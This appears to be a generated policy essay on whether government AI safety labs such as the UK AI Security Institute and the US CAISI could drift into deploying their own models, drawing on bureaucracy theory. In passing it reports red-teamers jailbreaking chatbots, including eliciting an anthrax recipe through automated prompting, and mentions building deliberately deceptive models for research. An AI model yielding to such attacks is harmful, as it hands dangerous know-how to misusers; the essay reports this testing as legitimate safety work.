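# How a government AI safety lab could drift from research into deploying its own model

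## What would count as a safety lab drifting into deployment?

A government safety lab is a publicly funded body whose main task is to study and reduce the risks of advanced AI. Britain set up the first one in November 2023. By May 2026 the United States, Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore had formed similar institutes, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

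The British and American labs mainly test models that companies have built. Some people want such a lab to train its own frontier model, one about as capable as the best at the time, and keep it for research. A model that good could also draft a minister's letters or answer a taxpayer's questions, and officials who know it exists may ask to use it. If the lab agrees, it has moved into deployment, which means making a model available for ordinary work to people outside the research team, such as officials, firms or the public.

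### What the British and American labs do now

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a research organisation inside the British government. It reports having more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year in funding, over £15 million for grants to outside researchers, and priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing. In *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), HM Treasury announced a further £120 million for it, without saying over how many years.

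Much of AISI's work is attacking models to see what they will do. The New York Times described four AISI experts who sent a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it produced a recipe for anthrax. The same team broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours. AISI passes such findings to the company that made the model, which tries to fix the fault. When Anthropic held back its Mythos model from the public in April 2026, AISI was the only government body outside the United States that got access to test it. AISI also researches ways to keep AI systems under human control, and it gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations.

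AISI has no power to order a company to do anything. According to its founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), it is not a regulator and is not responsible for decisions to release a model.

The American counterpart is smaller and belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By the end of September 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though most writing about it still uses CAISI. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* describes six small teams, none of which was hiring.

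Published figures for CAISI's budget differ because part of the money is a loan. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for 2026. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, counts about $15 million because it adds half of a two-year, $10 million loan. This probably explains why ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of that of AISI, its British counterpart, while Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's. The Transformer article also puts AISI's staff at more than three times CAISI's. The Institute for Progress thinks CAISI would need at least $84 million a year to do all the work that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan assigns to it.

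CAISI gets access to models through voluntary agreements. It signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, as NIST announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continue on revised terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often provide versions with the safeguards weakened or removed, so testers can measure what a model can do without full safeguards. Specialists from more than ten agencies take part through a task force that NIST convenes.

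Some of CAISI's work already comes close to running a service. It has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the federal government's purchasing agency, to help evaluate models being procured for USAi, a platform that gives federal agencies access to AI tools. CAISI's Applied Systems team runs field tests in workplaces to record which systems people prefer and how much more they get done. A March 2026 NIST slide deck lists support for the spread and adoption of AI first among CAISI's focus areas. CAISI supplies measurements and advice, and the models belong to companies, so this work is not deployment in the sense above. But it shows that a lab can have adoption among its aims, and contacts with federal buyers, before it has a model to offer.

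### The case for a lab's own model

People who want a government safety lab to train a model point first to gaps in outside testing. The Times found that AISI's researchers get no information about how companies train the leading models. With its own model, a lab would have the full training data and the weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which determine how it behaves). It could train the same model twice with one change in the data and see whether that change caused a bad behavior. It could deliberately build a deceptive model and check whether detection methods catch it. It could also stop a training run halfway to examine the model. Companies have reasons to refuse such requests, from trade secrets to the cost of computing. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports a related argument that Representative Jay Obernolte made for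 shared public computing, that as costs rise, advanced research may happen only in private at large companies. The lab would end up with a research model, which only its own staff and approved researchers use.

### The steps from research to service

Several stages lie between a research model and a public chatbot, and the lab's obligations change at each. The table lists these stages in rough order, mostly with Britain in mind. Exact duties vary by country.

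| Step | Users | Uptime | Legal duties that arrive | Where new money goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff study the model | Dozens of researchers | None; an experiment waits | Security of the weights, data law for personal data in the training set | The training run and research computing |
| Outside researchers share it | Perhaps hundreds, each with approval | Loose; a project slips | Access contracts, vetting, rules on publication | Accounts and a small access team |
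| The lab uses it for office work | The lab's managers, finance and policy staff | Office hours, with old tools as a fallback | Record-keeping and freedom of information for what it drafts | Very little; spare computing covers it |
| One department pilots it | Hundreds or thousands of officials | Office hours, with someone to call | A data-protection assessment, security approval, an agreement on who answers for errors | Training, a help desk, an evaluation |
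| Government offers it to all officials | Up to hundreds of thousands | A formal target and engineers on call | Accessibility, audit, duties to departments that rely on it | Computing that grows with use, a permanent operations team |
| The public can use it | Possibly millions | Day and night | Equality law, complaints, protection of children, claims over harmful answers | Abuse monitoring and public support |

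Deployment begins partway through the third row of the table. A researcher who asks the model to summarise experiment logs is still using it within the research team, but a finance officer who uses it to write to a supplier is outside that team and doing ordinary work. Most people would call such a tiny deployment harmless. It is also the easiest step in the table and the least likely to need anyone's permission, which makes it a natural place for drift to start.

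The burden grows most when a lab moves from a pilot to offering its model to the whole of government. A target of 99.9% uptime allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. Keeping one engineer on duty around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or between five and six full-time people after allowing for leave and training. Keeping two on duty would take about eleven people, roughly a tenth of the technical staff that AISI reports. A training run is expensive but ends, whereas a service brings a monthly bill that rises with the number of users.

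Two cases don't fit neatly into the table. The first is a field test, in which ordinary workers use a model so that the lab can measure the results. This is an experiment if the workers lose access when the study ends, but a pilot if they keep using the model because they have come to like it. The second case is publishing the model's weights. A lab might post them online so that scientists elsewhere can repeat its experiments, but anyone could then run the model for any purpose. This would deploy the model to the public in one step, even without a help desk or an uptime target, and the lab would have no practical way to take it back.

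### Drift, decision and design

A lab could reach the lower rows of the table through small steps that nobody planned, because ministers openly decided it should, or because its founders always meant it to. Strictly, only the first is mission creep, which means the gradual growth of an organisation's work beyond its founding purpose without one clear decision to change that purpose. People tend to use the term for all three.

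The phrase "mission creep" comes from American writing on the intervention in Somalia. The Washington Post columnist Jim Hoagland was among the first to use it in print, in 1993, as a mission to protect food deliveries turned into a campaign against a militia leader. The United Nations Security Council had voted in March 1993 to widen the mandate (the tasks and powers an organisation formally holds) to include disarmament and help in rebuilding the state. What critics called creep was therefore partly an open decision and partly troops on the ground doing a little more each month.

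For a safety lab, creep might run like this. The policy team starts using the research model because it is free and already on the network. A neighbouring office asks for accounts. Someone proposes a pilot, partly to collect data on real use, and when the pilot ends nobody wants to switch it off. The founding document stays the same throughout, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere:

- accounts that belong to people with no research project
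- a pilot that has outlived its final report
- job adverts for support staff or a product manager
- user numbers in the annual report, next to the list of papers
- a growing share of computing spent on answering users' queries instead of running experiments

AISI's founding paper is a fair baseline because it gives the institute three core functions: evaluations, foundational safety research and the exchange of information. But the paper also lets the institute adjust its activities within its general mission, so those activities could change quite a lot before anyone had to amend the paper.

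An open decision to deploy is easier to spot than drift. A minister announces it, and the government amends the lab's founding document and adds a budget line for the service, probably with a target such as a number of officials using it by a certain date. A named person is responsible for the result. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made a similarly open decision about CAISI in June 2025, when he re-established it under a new name and with new directives, though that decision concerned testing and standards rather than deployment. No statute prevented him from doing so. A House committee did not vote to put the centre into law until June 2026, in a bill that would authorise $20 million a year.

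Some decisions from above are much less open, and CAISI again provides examples. Reports emerged in June 2026 that it had been ordered to stop publishing its test findings. Senator Ted Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) asked the White House to let publication continue. The halt may not have been total, because NIST's page for the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House. In November, two former officials described an informal arrangement under which staff report to the White House, according to ABC News. If an instruction to deploy a model arrived this way, outsiders would see new users and an unchanged mandate, and would reasonably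 mistake it for drift unless a leak or legislative inquiry revealed the instruction.

If a lab planned to deploy its model from the start, there are signs before the model exists. The first business case names users and includes running costs. Britain's 2014 copyright exception for computer analysis of texts covers only non-commercial research, so a lab that pays for wider data rights probably has other uses in mind. Safety researchers may want a model with no safeguards, or with a planted flaw to find, and neither would be suitable for use in a tax office. A lab that spends heavily on making its model polite, reliable and hard to misuse may be studying those properties, but it is also building something that officials could use.

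The hardest case to classify is one where ministers approve a service that already exists. Suppose 3,000 officials use a lab's model in a pilot that has run two years too long, and a minister then announces that it will become permanent. This is a clear, documented decision, but it was a free one only if the minister could still have said no without taking away a tool those officials had come to rely on. If not, the lab had drifted into deployment before the announcement, and the useful evidence is the date when people outside the lab began to depend on the model and the date when anyone with authority first agreed that they should.

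## Do existing and proposed safety labs have a mandate to deploy?

To tell whether a lab has drifted, we need to know what its founders asked it to do. Britain's case is slightly complicated because AISI grew out of a body that ministers had set up partly to get AI into public services.

Rishi Sunak's government announced this body, the Foundation Model Taskforce, on 24 April 2023. A foundation model is a large AI model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that people can adapt to many tasks. Ministers promised in the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* (2023) to build "sovereign" national capabilities so that public services could benefit from such models. The taskforce would spend its £100 million on infrastructure for foundation models and on procurement for public services. Ministers expected the first pilots within six months.

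The announcement also covered safety, mostly as a way to get people to adopt AI. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, said that safe and reliable systems would give businesses and the public the trust they needed to use them. Ministers did not say whether the taskforce would train a British model, pay a company to train one or buy existing models. In any of these cases, a pilot in a hospital or a school would have put AI in front of ordinary workers, so a taskforce that followed its first instructions closely would have deployed AI, or come very close.

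### The turn to safety

In June 2023 Sunak's government made Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, the taskforce's chair. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* (2023) made safety research a key focus for the coming months, ahead of the first global AI safety summit, which Britain was to host that autumn. The leading AI companies had promised the taskforce early or priority access to their models. Ministers still wanted economic growth, better public services and British capability in foundation models, but they no longer mentioned pilots.

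On 7 September the government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023). Hogarth's reason, given in its first progress report, was that more capable models could bring serious risks, for example in cybersecurity and biology, and that without a neutral tester the companies would be checking their own work. Ministers told the UK Parliament much the same. Hogarth described the mission as building a research team that could evaluate risk at the frontier. When he arrived in June, the department employed one researcher with frontier AI experience. Eleven weeks later the team had more than 50 years of such experience combined. Hogarth's report covers hiring, partnerships and computing, but does not mention a public-service pilot. The closest it comes is an advisory board seat for Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor who could speak about the use of AI in frontline work.

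The UK's Frontier AI Taskforce still officially had its original aims. *Frontier AI Taskforce*, a summary by the British technology trade association techUK, lists finding new uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening British capabilities alongside safety research.

The formal split came in November 2023, when the government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute (AISI). In the founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) gave AISI the taskforce's safety research and evaluations and kept the other two jobs, including the public-sector one, as its own policy work. This division is the closest thing AISI has to a rule against deployment, but ministers did not forbid AISI to take up the public-sector job again.

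Both supporters and opponents of deployment could cite other parts of the founding paper. AISI may build "products for AI governance", such as secure ways to fine-tune a system (train it further) on sensitive data. It may also give other parts of government technical support to understand AI systems and respond to them. Neither is a chatbot for officials, but a manager could cite both to justify piloting one. But AISI is also supposed to do research that companies and universities cannot or will not do, and to complement private testing firms without competing with them. An office assistant fits badly with those aims, since companies already sell plenty of them. DSIT assumed that AISI would study other people's models, and neither planned for AISI to build its own nor ruled it out.

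This history is evidence that public bodies can drop tasks as well as add them. A little over six months after planning pilots, the taskforce had a mission that included none. Giving them up did not cost it money. DSIT promised to continue the taskforce's 2024–25 level of funding every year until the end of the decade, as long as AISI could show it still needed the money.

But the circumstances made the change easy. Judging by Hogarth's progress report, the taskforce had no users who would lose a service. The department was willing to keep the tasks that the institute dropped, and Sunak was about to host a summit on safety. A lab whose model thousands of officials already used would find it much harder to stop. So the British case shows that ministers can turn a body away from deployment before it starts, but it offers very little evidence on whether they can do so afterwards.

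### From safety to security

Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that replaced Sunak's, renamed the institute again in February 2025. Kyle (2025) told Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee, in a letter that "AI Security Institute" would better reflect a focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle also thought the name was closer to what the public expected of such a body. AISI would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech, which Kyle left to other parts of the department. A new team would research criminal misuse with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry.

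The change left AISI poorly suited to running a general service, because any government tool that helps to decide people's benefits or visas needs a lot of work on bias, and Kyle had just told AISI to leave that subject alone. It also tied AISI more closely to people with operational jobs in policing, defence and cybersecurity, though Kyle described joint research with them and did not mention tools. Still, if AISI did have a powerful model of its own, a cyber-defence team would be a more likely first user than a tax office, because AISI's staff would already know the people and the problem.

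### The July 2026 reorganisation

On 22 July 2026 Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, broke up DSIT. He moved responsibility for AI strategy, AI adoption in the public sector and AISI to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) explains all three transfers by the government's urgent wish to transform the civil service with AI. Because one sentence covers all three, it probably should not be taken literally to mean that Burnham moved a safety lab to speed up adoption. But the government gave no separate, safety-related reason for moving AISI.

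A new AI Taskforce followed two days later, with the job of transforming public services and increasing growth. According to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026), it would also lead AI adoption across the public sector. Patrick Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, chairs it and reports to the prime minister. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, leads it politically and attends Cabinet. The taskforce is part of the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, which also took over responsibility for AISI.

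The taskforce and AISI also share some people. Coleman and Lawrence's *The new AI taskforce should have one mission* reports that the official heading the taskforce is Ollie Ilott, a founding director of AISI who had joined Hogarth's team from Downing Street in September 2023. In September 2026 the government appointed Jade Leung, until then AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, as both vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to the taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026).

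AISI and public-sector adoption were both in DSIT from 2023 until the department's end, so the July changes did not simply reverse the 2023 split. They brought both closer to the prime minister and gave them more people in common. The jobs that DSIT had separated from AISI now belong to a neighbouring unit under Ilott, who helped to build AISI. If his taskforce needed a model that no company would supply, he would know whom to ask at AISI.

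The reorganisation also moved AISI away from the government's own software developers. The Government Digital Service went to the culture department and took with it the Incubator for AI, a team that makes AI tools for officials. Dunlop, writing for the Institute for Government, a think tank, criticised this in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination* because the AI minister now answers for work in two departments, neither of which has the digital service. The move could protect AISI from drifting into deployment, since the engineers who would normally run a service for officials now work for a different minister. But it could also make drift more likely, because a taskforce with a mission to spread AI, and without the government's main digital team in the same department, might start to borrow AISI's hundred or so technical staff.

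So far there is little sign that AISI is moving into deployment. In October 2026 the government announced that it would expand two pilots in which frontier AI had helped find and fix over a thousand possible weaknesses in its computer systems. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) gives AISI different work, which is to evaluate the latest models and, with the National Cyber Security Centre, plan how to respond to incidents involving AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision). On the same day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026) gave AISI a significant role in international work on technical standards. Both roles are close to what AISI was doing before July.

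Other programmes now also pursue the taskforce's original aims of April 2023. Sovereign AI, a separate programme, backs British start-ups, and the UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* offers them the same sum that Sunak gave the taskforce. As long as ministers can pay companies to pursue these aims, they have less reason to ask a safety lab to do so.

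In late 2026, people outside government mostly argued about other weaknesses. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, asked whether AISI was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, worried that AISI depends on companies' goodwill for access to their models. A US export order had cut off its access to Anthropic's newest models that June. These worries are arguments for giving a lab legal powers, and nobody in this debate was proposing a chatbot for civil servants. But unreliable access is also the best argument for a lab to train its own model, which it would have to do before deploying one.

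None of the British changes needed an Act of Parliament. Sunak, Kyle and Burnham each changed the body's name, tasks or place in government by announcing the change. The paperwork has been slower to change, and at the end of November 2026 the web page carrying de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) still described AISI as part of DSIT, four months after Burnham had dissolved that department.

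### The American mandate

The American lab has never had a phase like the one in April 2023. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, two days after President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI, and assigned it testing and guidance. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. When Howard Lutnick turned the institute into CAISI that June, he made it the AI industry's main contact in government for testing and joint research. He told it to focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, assess foreign AI systems, and resist foreign regulation that would burden American companies. The White House's AI Action Plan gave it more evaluations to do in July 2025.

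Lutnick's instructions did not include building a model or running one for other people. In that sense CAISI would have to drift further than AISI, whose parent body once listed pilots among its tasks. But CAISI's mandate is no harder to rewrite than AISI's, since Congress has not yet put the centre into law. A commerce secretary who wanted CAISI to offer federal staff a model could tell it to do so, though in practice its six small teams could not run the service.

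### Sentinel

People who design a lab from scratch can settle these questions in advance. Tony Blair, the former Labour prime minister, and William Hague, a former Conservative leader, tried to do so in June 2023, around the time Hogarth took over the taskforce. In the Tony Blair Institute's *New National Purpose* (2023), they proposed a national laboratory, provisionally named Sentinel, to test, understand and control advanced AI. It would receive money diverted from AI work at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, which they thought had fallen behind. As a guide to scale, they cited DeepMind, the London AI company, which had been spending about £1 billion a year before its merger with Google's other AI team.

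Sentinel's purpose would be to assess and understand the frontier, and not to push it further "absent safety improvements". That exception weakens the limit considerably, because a lab that had made a model safer could argue that it was entitled to make it more capable too. Sentinel would also design models, because one of its objectives would be to find kinds of AI that are easier to interpret and control. If it succeeded, the lab would have a safer model than the commercial ones officials were using, which would be a strong argument for giving them access to it.

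The proposal lists "red lines" that would probably cause Sentinel to fail if crossed. To stay within them, Sentinel needs enough money to work at the cutting edge, freedom from ordinary civil service rules, a technical expert in charge and strong information security. None of the red lines prohibits serving users. The security requirement would help prevent this in practice, since a lab that has to contain dangerous systems cannot hand out thousands of accounts. But the freedom to make quick deals with companies would make it easier to find a partner to run a service.

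Blair and Hague wanted Sentinel to grow into a regulator. Within five years it would oversee AI internationally, loosely on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency. They suggested that companies might have to let Sentinel evaluate their most capable models before selling them to member governments. If Sentinel also offered those governments a model, it would be judging its own competitors, and companies would have good reason to complain. This conflict of interest would protect against deployment better than anything on the list of red lines, but only once Sentinel had the regulatory role.

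In the same report, Blair and Hague did want the state to deploy AI, but they gave that job to the Foundation Model Taskforce, which was to promote both research and "deployment of these technologies into the real world". One body would study frontier AI and another would put AI to use. The government made a similar split five months later, except that the taskforce became the safety lab and the department kept the job of finding uses for AI.

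### CERN for AI

The European proposal, *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), comes from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. It describes a single public institution, named after the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, that would both advance the science of trustworthy general-purpose AI and speed up useful applications. The institution would therefore only partly fit the definition of a safety lab.

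It would work in four areas: foundational research into how models work and how to make them reliable, scaling (building large models with those methods), applications such as cybersecurity tools and power-grid management, and hardware. It would cost €30–35 billion over the first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. Most of the money would come from the EU, member countries and companies. It could also raise money by licensing models, renting out spare computing power, and letting companies fund particular programmes in return for part of the intellectual property.

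The plan for releasing models has three stages, which depend on how dangerous the models are:

- At first the institution would publish its models openly, so that small firms could build on them.
- Once open release became too risky, it would license the weights to approved companies, which would pay towards its programmes and run the products themselves.
- For models with extreme security risks, it would keep the weights and serve customers directly through a new product team.

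All of these count as deployment, including open publication. Licensing is a form of handover (the transfer of a working system to a separate operator). The Centre for Future Generations prefers it for models that are not open, partly so that the institution can stay focused on research. Only the last stage turns the lab into a service provider. The more dangerous a model is, the less its makers want anyone else to hold a copy, so they end up running it themselves.

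Petropoulos and colleagues expect direct service to be rare. Whether it is depends on where the risk thresholds are set and how fast models improve. If each generation is more capable than the last, more models will cross the thresholds, and direct service could become routine for the institution without anyone changing the plan. They also expect that revenue from direct service could exceed the cost of the research programmes, which would make the service hard to give up.

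They do worry about mission drift, and their main protection is to reserve at least 25% of computing and staff spending for foundational research, because otherwise resources "might naturally drift toward quick wins and immediate applications". This is more concrete than anything in AISI's founding paper, and an outsider could check it every year. But 25% is rather low for anyone who cares mainly about safety, since up to three quarters of that spending could go to scaling, applications and hardware without breaking the rules.

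The blueprint also includes a Scaling and Deployment Board of independent experts, whom the executive director could not overrule or dismiss. Despite its name, the board would only advise on scaling and on how widely to release models. It would also help write the safety and security framework and audit how well staff followed it. A separate Mission Alignment Board would carry out internal audits and publish parts of them. A Member Representative Board of politicians from the participating countries would have the final say on major releases, and each country's voting power could depend partly on how much it had paid.

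Those countries would have mixed motives. The proposed legal form is a Joint Undertaking, a type of EU partnership between public and private bodies, and it would let members share in the profits if the governing board agreed. Petropoulos and colleagues warn that countries might favour programmes that help their own industries, and they want politicians to stay out of daily management. But they leave strategic decisions to the politicians, and whether to release a large model is a strategic decision. On paper, the countries could release a model even if the experts objected.

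### Who would have to drift?

Deploying a model would take AISI beyond its mandate. Since November 2023 its job has been to study AI, and its founding paper left public-sector uses to other officials. If ordinary civil servants began to rely on an AISI model without a decision by ministers, that would be mission creep in the strict sense. But little in writing prevents deployment, and since July 2026 the same office has had both the power to remove that restriction and a strong interest in adoption. A Cabinet Office announcement, like those that made the earlier changes, would be enough to make deployment official policy.

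CAISI would also have to drift into deploying its own model, or get a new instruction to do so. If Sentinel were built, deploying its own model would go against the purpose Blair and Hague gave it, but would not cross any of their red lines.

CERN for AI would be following its plan if it offered models to users, as the taskforce of April 2023 would have been. People who object to a public lab doing this should therefore object to the blueprint, since deployment would not break a commitment. Drift at CERN for AI might instead mean that the share of spending on foundational research falls below a quarter, or that the product team starts to serve models that a licensed company could safely have run.

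## Why do public agencies take on new tasks?

Neither AISI nor CAISI has instructions to offer anyone a model. Whether they would do so anyway depends partly on what managers of public agencies want, which economists and political scientists have debated for more than fifty years. Some think managers want money, which would lead a lab with a capable model to seek users. Others think managers mostly want to be left alone, which would lead the lab to avoid users.

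### The case that agencies want bigger budgets

The economist William Niskanen gave the best-known version of the money theory. In *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy*, Niskanen (1968) assumed that officials try to get the largest possible budget for their bureau, meaning an agency funded mainly by a grant. Pay, power and reputation tend to rise with the budget, and even an official who wants none of these needs money to change things. Niskanen developed the argument in a 1971 book, *Bureaucracy and Representative Government*.

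The theory depends on how a bureau gets its money. A bureau offers the legislature a whole year's work for a single sum, whereas a shop sells things one at a time and customers stop buying when the next item isn't worth its price. Friedman explains in *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets* that the bureau knows what each amount of work would cost and the legislature does not, so the bureau can exaggerate the cost of doing less. The legislature then faces something close to a take-it-or-leave-it offer, which it will accept if the whole package is worth at least slightly more than the price.

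In the 1971 version, the most that the funder would pay for a quantity Q of the service is B = aQ − bQ². The lowest possible cost of providing it is C = cQ + dQ². Here a is the value of the first unit and c is its cost, while b and d set how fast value falls and cost rises as the service grows. The bureau expands until its budget only just covers its costs. Setting B equal to C and dividing by Q gives a − bQ = c + dQ, so the bureau produces

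Q = (a − c)/(b + d).

At the efficient amount, one more unit is worth exactly what it costs. That happens when a − 2bQ = c + 2dQ, which gives half as much.

Suppose a lab offers its model to civil servants, and let Q be the number of accounts in thousands. Take a = 100, b = 1, c = 60 and d = 0, so that the first account is worth £100 a year to the funder and every account costs £60 a year to run. The lab provides 40,000 accounts, but the efficient number is 20,000. At 20,000 the service is worth £1.6 million and costs £1.2 million, so the public gains £400,000. At 40,000 it is worth £2.4 million and costs the same, so the public gains nothing. The last account is worth £20 but costs £60. The funder accepts this because it is no worse off than with no service.

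The funder wouldn't pay anything for accounts beyond a certain number, which is 50,000 in the example. If the running cost fell to £40 an account, the formula would give 60,000, but the lab would stop at 50,000, collect £2.5 million and need only £2 million of it. Niskanen expected a bureau in this position to have plenty of "fat" and no wish to find out its own minimum costs. A safety lab could easily end up in this position, because it would already have paid for the training run out of its research budget, and extra users would cost it only computing and support.

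Niskanen thought bureaus would spend a significant part of their time promoting demand for their services, with help from their suppliers. If he was right, a lab that owned a capable model would promote it. The lab's suppliers would be chip makers and data-centre owners, who profit from a large service whether or not officials get much out of it.

Competition considerably weakens the push to expand. In one of Niskanen's examples, where unit costs rise with output, a bureau produces two-thirds more than a competitive industry would. If the funder's demand is nearly flat, as it roughly is when the funder can buy something similar elsewhere, the excess falls to about a fifth. Governments can already buy AI assistants from several companies, and no minister would pay a lab much more than the market price for an ordinary one. So even a lab seeking a bigger budget would gain most from offering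 something only it could provide, such as a model for classified work.

### Free money and total money

Conybeare (1984) showed in *Bureaucracy, Monopoly, and Competition* that the doubling result holds only if the bureau can make its all-or-nothing offer. Suppose instead that the funder pays a set price for each account. With running costs of £60 per account, the lab in the example can't go beyond 20,000 accounts, because it would have to charge less than they cost. With running costs of £40, it would stop at 25,000, where its income peaks, although 30,000 would be efficient, so a lab that still wants as much money as possible would provide too little. Miller and Moe (1983) similarly concluded that budget-maximising need not lead to oversupply when the legislature can bargain too.

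Two other economists, Jean-Luc Migué and Gérard Bélanger, objected to this motive in 1974. They argued that managers get little pleasure from money they must spend on the minimum cost of a service. Managers enjoy the discretionary budget, the part left over after covering that cost, which they can spend on extra staff, better equipment or projects they like. In the example, the discretionary budget is 40Q − Q², in thousands of pounds, which is largest at 20,000 accounts. A lab director who wanted the largest discretionary budget would therefore choose the efficient size of service, accept a total budget of £1.6 million instead of £2.4 million, and have £400,000 to spend freely.

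Niskanen later accepted, in an essay for a 1991 collection, that officials try to maximise their discretionary budget rather than their total budget.

The revised theory is more worrying for a safety lab than the original because it can apply even if nobody there cares about the service. Researchers who would hate to run a help desk might still agree to a modest service if the money left over paid for experiments they couldn't otherwise afford. The two theories also make different predictions about what would happen if the Treasury required all the service's funding to be spent on the service. A lab that wanted a large total budget would still accept, but one that wanted money to spend as it chose would lose interest.

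### What the tests found

If a bureau already has the largest budget it can get, it shouldn't be able to raise that budget by doing less. Economists can test this by estimating how strongly demand for a public service responds to its price. If the response is weak (an elasticity below one), the bureau could bring in more money by cutting output, so it is not maximising its budget. Conybeare cites a survey of three studies in which only six of 19 such estimates were above one.

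That is a poor result for the theory, but most of the studies in this literature were of local government, where a council can see fairly well what its money buys. A safety lab's funder can see much less. Very few officials in any finance ministry could judge whether a training run should cost £50 million or £150 million, and Niskanen assumed that funders lack this kind of knowledge.

*The Budget-Maximizing Bureaucrat* (Blais and Dion, 1991) collects many kinds of tests of the budget-maximising theory, including how public employees vote and whether the theory works outside America. One chapter, *Bureaucrats and Budgetary Outcomes* (Kiewiet, 1991), reports an earlier estimate that rising public demand explained only about half of the growth in the public sector. The estimate does not show that budget-maximising officials caused the other half, and Conybeare points out that Niskanen's theory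 addresses how large government spending is, not why it grows.

Government Executive (2002) describes a 1996 survey in which the political scientist Julie Dolan compared senior American federal executives with the general public. The executives wanted less spending than the public on 13 of 15 programmes. On Social Security, 47% of the public wanted more spending, against fewer than 10% of the executives. This is decent evidence that officials are not keen on public spending in general. It is weaker evidence about their own agencies, since a manager who wants less spending elsewhere may still want a bigger budget for their own agency.

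### Agencies that say no

James Q. Wilson, an American political scientist who had spent years observing police forces and federal agencies, disagreed with the budget theorists. In a 1978 book on the FBI and narcotics agents, quoted in The New York Sun, he wrote that "it is the desire for autonomy, and not for large budgets" that mainly drives public executives. According to The Regulatory Review's *What Happens in Real Bureaucracies* (2012), he made the point again in his general textbook, *Bureaucracy* (1989), writing that agencies "are not billiard balls".

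Wilson used "autonomy" to mean, roughly, the freedom to do a distinctive job without rivals or outsiders interfering. In the 1989 book, he advises agency heads to look for tasks that nobody else is doing and to fight anyone who tries to take theirs. He also advises them to avoid joint ventures, work that differs a lot from the agency's core job, and anything that will create divided or hostile constituencies.

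A chatbot for civil servants fails nearly all of these tests. Companies and government digital teams already supply such tools, and running one has little to do with studying dangerous models. Users would complain when it broke. Worse, the companies that let AISI and CAISI test their models would dislike having their tester as a competitor. According to The Regulatory Review, Wilson also noticed that American agencies, which once had loyal allies in Congress and industry, had come to face mostly critics competing for influence. A lab that took on 100,000 users would gain more critics.

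The FBI is Wilson's best example of an agency refusing a task. J. Edgar Hoover, its director for almost half a century, kept it out of drug enforcement, largely because drug money corrupts the police who come into contact with it. He refused even though the FBI could easily have gotten more agents and a bigger budget for the work. *Getting Down to Details*, Reason's review of Wilson's 1989 book, cites the FBI's reluctance to join the drug war as one of the book's memorable details.

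But a wish for autonomy could also push a lab towards deployment. If a rival team in government started to build models, the lab might offer a service to remain the state's AI experts. Income from the service could also make the lab less dependent on one minister's goodwill. This is a weakness in Wilson's theory, because someone who already knows what an agency did can usually find an autonomy reason for it. The theory is only useful if the prediction is made first. For a lab with a research model, I would base the prediction on who is already doing the job and who would be angry if the lab took it on. Today, both suggest that the lab would refuse.

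### Officials who shape their own jobs

Patrick Dunleavy, a British political scientist, tried to refute the economists' model of bureaucracy but ended up with his own version of it. *The Dunleavy and Niskanen Models of Bureaucracy* (Dollery and Hamburger, 1995) explains his argument that a bigger budget benefits everyone in a bureau, especially junior staff, because it pays for more jobs and promotions at their level. But senior officials have to fight for that budget, and they have better ways to improve their own lives.

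Dunleavy also split the budget into parts. The core budget pays for the bureau's own staff and running costs. The bureau budget adds other spending it is directly responsible for, and the programme budget adds money it supervises but passes on to other public bodies. Senior officials benefit mainly from the first two, while the programme budget brings most of the scrutiny. A pensions office that pays out another £1 billion faces more parliamentary questions, but its staff's working conditions do not improve.

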